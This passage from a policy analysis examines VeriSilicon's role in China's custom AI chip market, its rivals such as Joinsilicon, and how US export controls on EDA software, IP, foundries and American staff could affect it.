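It is less clear how far this applies to VeriSilicon's customers. Custom chips for training large models also need HBM, and new designs do not increase its supply. If that supply is fixed, VeriSilicon's work mainly affects which companies get AI chips and how well those chips suit their software. Total AI computing power would rise only if the new designs did more with each stack of HBM.

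But some custom chips, such as video processors and chips for running smaller models, can use ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models and for running models on a large scale, which still leaves many uses. VeriSilicon's customers have also committed to more than RMB 15 billion of production. They would be unlikely to do that unless they expected to have memory for the chips, so either they have a supply of HBM or many of their chips don't need it.

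Internet companies can also buy finished chips. Patel and colleagues report that Cambricon's chips are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance. A company that buys them doesn't need VeriSilicon to get AI chips made in China. It might need VeriSilicon to get a chip designed around its own models, and the value of that depends on how much better the custom chip is.

### What would be lost without VeriSilicon

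VeriSilicon has at least one Chinese rival that does much the same work. Joinsilicon Microelectronics (中茵微電子), a Beijing company, applied on 29 March 2026 to list in Hong Kong, Finet reported. It designs custom chips, licenses IP and arranges production. Custom AI chips brought in about 90% of its 2025 revenue of RMB 484 million. It says it has delivered a 4-nanometre AI server chip that supports HBM. Its IP business focuses on high-speed interfaces, where VeriSilicon's position is less certain.

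CIC ranks Joinsilicon third among Chinese design-service firms by revenue from custom AI chips, so at least one firm other than VeriSilicon ranks above it. The Taiwanese design houses that VeriSilicon compares itself with also compete where export rules let them take the work.

The gap between the two companies is smaller in AI design than in total revenue. Joinsilicon earned RMB 203 million from design in 2025. If AI made up the same share of that as of its whole business, its AI design revenue was about RMB 183 million. VeriSilicon earned about RMB 360 million from AI design in the first nine months of 2026. VeriSilicon is clearly ahead, but a customer looking for an alternative would find some existing AI design capacity at Joinsilicon.

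If VeriSilicon closed tomorrow, Huawei would hardly be affected. Cambricon and other companies with their own design teams might lose a supplier of IP blocks and some extra engineers. Customers that had not yet started a project would go to Joinsilicon or another design house, hire engineers of their own, or buy finished chips.

Customers in the middle of a project would be worse off. VeriSilicon had 110 designs under way in September, and a new design house would have to learn each one before continuing it, or start again. A design normally takes 9 to 12 months, so a delay of about a year seems a reasonable guess for the more complex chips. Some customers would wait longer because the rivals could not take on all that work at once. Joinsilicon had 317 technical staff at the end of 2025, compared with 1,883 in research and development at VeriSilicon. In time, VeriSilicon's engineers would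 find jobs with its rivals and former customers.

Without VeriSilicon, companies waiting for chips already in production would still have finished designs, but VeriSilicon holds the contracts with the factories and negotiates the prices. Each customer would need a foundry willing to deal with it directly, or another intermediary able to handle the volume. Joinsilicon's revenue from delivering chips was RMB 238 million in 2025, about a sixth of what VeriSilicon earned from mass production that year and less than 2% of the production orders VeriSilicon now has in hand.

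## What controls on design software, IP and services would do to VeriSilicon

The United States cannot simply forbid VeriSilicon to design chips for a Chinese cloud company. American export law covers goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, and some activities of American people and companies. It normally doesn't cover the work of an engineer in Shanghai for a customer in Hangzhou. But US rules can restrict the software the engineer uses, the foreign IP in the design, the foundry that makes the chip, VeriSilicon's American staff and subsidiary, or VeriSilicon itself.

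Foundries matter most at the moment. On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, closed the route Chinese designers usually used to get advanced chips made abroad without a licence. All the production orders VeriSilicon has reported so far predate the rule.

None of the rules and proposals discussed here targets VeriSilicon by name. Kharon came closest in its 2025 warning to investors, suggesting that American EDA vendors and riskier Chinese partners such as VeriSilicon could attract regulatory action, but it proposed no measures.

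### Putting VeriSilicon on the Entity List

The most direct measure would be to add VeriSilicon to the Entity List. It does not appear to be on the list now. One of its main suppliers in 2025 was a US-headquartered foundry, which would be surprising if American companies had needed a licence for each sale to VeriSilicon. There is no sign that the US has listed VeriSilicon since.

If BIS listed VeriSilicon, American companies would need a licence to sell it design software or IP, and BIS generally reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. Vivante, VeriSilicon's subsidiary in California, would probably need a licence to send graphics technology to Shanghai.

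An ordinary listing would not necessarily stop TSMC or Samsung, because they make their chips outside the United States. But BIS can extend a listing to foreign-made products that depend on American technology. In October 2023, it did this to 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced computing chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Such a listing would threaten VeriSilicon's production business as well as its design work.

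BIS also introduced a rule in September 2025 that extends restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, according to BIS's *News and Updates* page. It suspended the rule for a year that November. VeriSilicon has no shareholder close to 50%, so the rule would not apply to it even without the suspension.

If the US put only VeriSilicon on an export-control list, its Chinese rivals could still buy American design tools. VeriSilicon's customers would lose time, but many could move to Joinsilicon or another design house. If the US restricted the tools for all of China, those rivals would lose access too, and the customers would have no other design house to move to.

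### Design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply 70% to 80% of China's EDA software, depending on which of Reinsch and Junusova's figures one uses. The US has restricted this software three times since 2022.

The first restriction, in August 2022, covered software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which foundries use in their newest processes. The most advanced process VeriSilicon reports using, at 4 nanometres, is still based on the previous type of transistor. The rule therefore hardly affects the company's current work, but would matter once its customers want chips with the newer transistors.

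The second set of controls, in December 2024, added software for packaging several chips together and for simulating manufacturing processes. Reinsch and Junusova write that sellers need a licence if they know the buyer will use these tools for advanced chips in China. Process simulation matters mainly to factories, but the packaging software could affect VeriSilicon's work on chiplets.

BIS also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program, needs the same licence as the program. Vendors often sell EDA software for a fixed term. A Chinese company that already has a restricted program could therefore lose access to it when the key expires.

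The third restriction was much broader. In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three big vendors. Cadence's letter required a licence for EDA software and related technology if any party to the transaction was in China, according to the law firm Kirkland's client note *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*. Chinese companies could keep using software they had already installed, but the vendors could not provide updates, patches or other services. BIS withdrew the letters about five weeks later, during trade negotiations with China.

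VeriSilicon's revenue in the following months is a poor measure of the harm the letters did, because most of it came from chips the company had already designed. Synopsys gave a better indication that September, when it told investors that its IP business had missed expectations partly because the restrictions had disrupted new designs in China.

Lasting restrictions like those of May 2025 would probably hurt VeriSilicon's most advanced projects first. EDA vendors build each foundry's process data into their software, so a designer moving to a new process needs an update. Engineers could keep working on an established process with their existing software, at least until their licence keys expired. Huawei's chip-design arm bought 10-year licences for tools that support designs down to 7 nanometres. It is unknown whether VeriSilicon has similar licences.

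Chinese software could fill some of the gap. Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA vendor, says its tools support designs down to 7 nanometres. But according to an industry report cited by Reinsch and Junusova, Chinese tools covered only about 70% of EDA categories in 2023. The experts they cite thought China was unlikely to develop leading tools for at least another decade.

VeriSilicon might also be able to use American software without importing it. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of ordinary commercial software on an American server as an export, provided they cannot download the software and do not receive code, a key or controlled technology. In principle, an engineer in Shanghai could design a chip this way. The arrangement would be fragile, because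 BIS could restrict this access and vendors might refuse to take the risk.

### Licensed IP and RISC-V

Proposals to restrict chip IP have been narrower than they sometimes sound. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) introduced a set of possible Western measures that included "IP licensing" and would "totally shut out the CCP". Only one of the 20 measures they listed restricts IP licensing, and it covers 200G SerDes, which run at 200 gigabits per second per lane. Another is simply to limit EDA tools. They said they were not advocating any of the measures specifically.

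A ban on 200G SerDes would mainly hurt customers who want to connect thousands of AI processors, since they would have to use slower links, or more of them. It would not affect VeriSilicon's NPU and video blocks, though VeriSilicon could lose access to the fastest blocks from Alphawave, which is now American-owned. But a ban would also remove foreign competition for any Chinese company able to build a 200G SerDes block, and both VeriSilicon and Joinsilicon sell high-speed interfaces.

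BIS may not need a new kind of rule to go further. Its May 2025 letter to Cadence covered technology as well as software, and Synopsys's disappointing IP sales suggest the restrictions affected IP in practice.

In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V. But anyone can read the RISC-V standard, and US export rules generally do not cover published technology. Chinese companies could go on using the standard even if American engineers had to stop working with them.

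The effect on VeriSilicon would probably be small. It might have to keep its small American research centres out of its RISC-V projects. Losing access to American RISC-V cores would be more inconvenient than restrictions on the standard itself, but VeriSilicon could still turn to Chinese suppliers.

### Foundries

VeriSilicon is more exposed at the foundry, because it places production orders for its customers. A case involving Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, illustrates the risk. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose order matched the silicon. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

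*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2025) announced both new Entity List additions and a new rule for foundries. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. BIS explained that customers could misstate a chip's capabilities and that foundries had trouble checking, sometimes because their contracts did not let them examine the design.

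The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The November 2026 rule removed two of them for designers based in certain countries, including China (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS had already closed the third to companies headquartered in China.

| How a Chinese designer could get an advanced chip made abroad | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
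| BIS approves or authorises the designer | No | No |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and certifies fewer than 30 billion transistors | Yes | No |
| An approved packaging firm certifies the same | Yes | No |
| BIS rules that the particular chip is not controlled | Yes | Yes |
| BIS grants a licence | Yes | Yes |

The transistor limit applied to the whole package, so a designer could not legally avoid it by splitting a large processor into chiplets. By comparison, Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has 54 billion transistors. Unless BIS cleared them individually, the AI chips that VeriSilicon had foreign foundries make for Chinese customers in 2025 and most of 2026 must therefore have been fairly small. This fits the earlier evidence that many of its customers' chips may not need HBM.

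Even small chips now need clearance. 郑 (2026), in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* ("With overseas foundries restricted, who will take the returning orders for Chinese chips?"), notes that the rule also affects chips for phones, cars and optical communications. 郑 cites market reports that TSMC had paused affected orders from mainland customers without a licence, and that Samsung had told some customers it was suspending supplies of chips awaiting review. TSMC had not responded to a request for comment.

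How badly this hurts VeriSilicon depends on what clearance it already has. The Chinese chip designer Rockchip says the rule does not affect it because it has always used licences and BIS classifications for advanced chips made abroad, according to Yicai's *瑞芯微：公司不受此次BIS新规影响* (2026). If VeriSilicon did the same for its largest projects, much of its production could continue, but if it relied on transistor counts, it has a serious problem.

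If VeriSilicon's production orders are split between factories in the same way as its 2025 spending with its main wafer suppliers, factories outside mainland China would fill roughly RMB 13 billion of the RMB 15 billion in orders. The rule would affect less than that, because some of those chips use older processes, and some may already have clearance or be for foreign customers.

VeriSilicon could move some designs to SMIC or another mainland foundry, but it would have to redo the physical layout and replace some IP blocks. It would earn design fees for this work, so the rule could increase its design revenue while delaying its production revenue. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that industry insiders think the effect depends on how strictly the US enforces the rule and whether Chinese factories have enough capacity.

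The same rule may increase demand for VeriSilicon's services. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Chinese internet company that can no longer rent that much abroad has more reason to order its own chip, but the rule also makes the chip harder to produce. 顾 (2026), in *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* ("What will be the effect of new US rules tightening Chinese chip firms' access to overseas foundries?"), expects AI model companies to suffer and Chinese AI chipmakers, foundries and equipment makers to benefit. VeriSilicon belongs to the group that might benefit, but it currently buys most of its wafers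 from overseas foundries.

The rule is still provisional, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

#### Who counts as the designer?

BIS added five definitions in January 2025 but did not define "designer", so it is unclear whether the term covers a firm like VeriSilicon, which may do all the engineering on a chip that carries another company's name. BIS kept companies off its approved lists if they had no record or credible plans of designing, packaging or testing chips, reasoning that they could not vouch for chips they had not worked on. By that logic, the designer is probably whoever did the engineering.

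The answer makes no difference for a Chinese customer, because the customer and VeriSilicon are both headquartered in China. It could matter a great deal for Google, Amazon or Microsoft. BIS included all three (Google through its parent, Alphabet) among the first 33 approved designers, but VeriSilicon is not eligible. An American company that wanted to avoid the question could hire Broadcom or Marvell, which are both approved.

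The Sophgo case raises a separate problem, which is that a foundry may know only what VeriSilicon tells it about the final customer. There is no evidence that VeriSilicon has passed chips to a company on the Entity List in the way TSMC's silicon reached Huawei. But if one of its customers did so, a foundry might stop work on all VeriSilicon's orders while it investigated, including those for uninvolved customers.

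### American staff and design services

Since October 2022, BIS has restricted what Americans may do to support the production of advanced chips in China. The restrictions concern factories, so they probably do not cover ordinary work at a design house. If BIS extended them to design, VeriSilicon would have to separate its American research centres from much of its Chinese work, and any American citizens or permanent residents among its managers in China might have to withdraw from that work. The company would lose some expertise, particularly in graphics, but most of its engineers could continue working.

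The US already limits what American offices can share. If an employee in Dallas shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague visiting the office, US law treats this as an export to China. Companies can apply for licences, and BIS approved 479 for Chinese nationals in 2022, according to Reinsch and Junusova.

Services provided by non-Americans are harder to control. Wiley recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of BIS's recent claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". If BIS's power over a data centre renting out American chips is open to argument, it has even less power over Chinese engineers selling their own labour.

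The November rule suggests a way round this. It restricts the rental of computing power indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips when the seller knows that a data centre will use them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS could similarly require a licence for EDA software when the vendor knows that the buyer will use it to design AI chips for other Chinese companies. VeriSilicon would then need to show its suppliers whom it works for, which it has been reluctant to do in public. None of the rules BIS announced on its news page in 2026, up to mid-November, includes such a requirement for EDA software.

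American companies already face penalties for unlicensed transfers of design technology. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence $95 million, and Cadence agreed to forfeit another $45 million in a parallel Justice Department case. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred EDA software, hardware and chip-design technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for the Chinese military. If Vivante supplied its graphics IP to a listed company without a licence, it could face a similar case.

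Foreign companies can be liable too. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without a licence. VeriSilicon would run a similar risk if it delivered TSMC-made chips to Huawei. The US cannot ban VeriSilicon's services as such, but it can already punish some of the transfers they might involve.

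### Have controls made VeriSilicon replace American technology?

Reinsch and Junusova argue that export controls encourage "design-out", the replacement of American technology with Chinese or third-country alternatives. American vendors then lose sales in China and have less money for research. In the paper's summary, they are more cautious about chip design, where they consider staff shortages and poor enforcement more prevalent threats to US economic security than design-out. Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and an industry group for design-software companies funded the paper. All three have an interest in the argument that controls reduce American firms' sales, although that does not make it wrong.

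Their own figures give it mixed support. Chinese vendors' share of China's EDA market rose from about 6% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020, before the US restricted any type of EDA software for all of China. By 2022 it had reached only 12.5%. Sanctions on Huawei, which began in 2019, may explain some of the early rise, but so may Chinese subsidies.

The opposing view is that partial controls give China time to adapt. Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote that "half measures will not work". McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that US controls on foreign-made products had proven effective and that the US should expand them. McGuire was discussing chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to copy than many kinds of chip IP, so the argument does not transfer easily to VeriSilicon.

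VeriSilicon has replaced little American technology in its own work. In 2024, after two years of tightening controls, it still took out a new licence for American IP and bought from a US-listed EDA vendor, and its later attempt to buy a Chinese supplier of RISC-V cores failed. The chips it designs with American tools may nevertheless help its customers replace American products, since a company with its own AI chip needs fewer from Nvidia.

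This supports the case for tighter controls in one respect, because earlier controls did not drive VeriSilicon away from American suppliers and the US therefore still has leverage over it. The evidence does not show that using that leverage would work. VeriSilicon has been able to buy most of what it needs, so it has had little reason to switch. Its customers' demand also does not seem to depend on American chips being unavailable. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and VeriSilicon's largest known burst of orders came three months later. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips may account for some of those orders.

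The November rule is a harder test of the design-out argument, because it affects something VeriSilicon cannot do without. Only a small share of the company's 2025 purchases came from the mainland foundry among its main suppliers. If that share rises quickly without deliveries falling, the argument will look much stronger.
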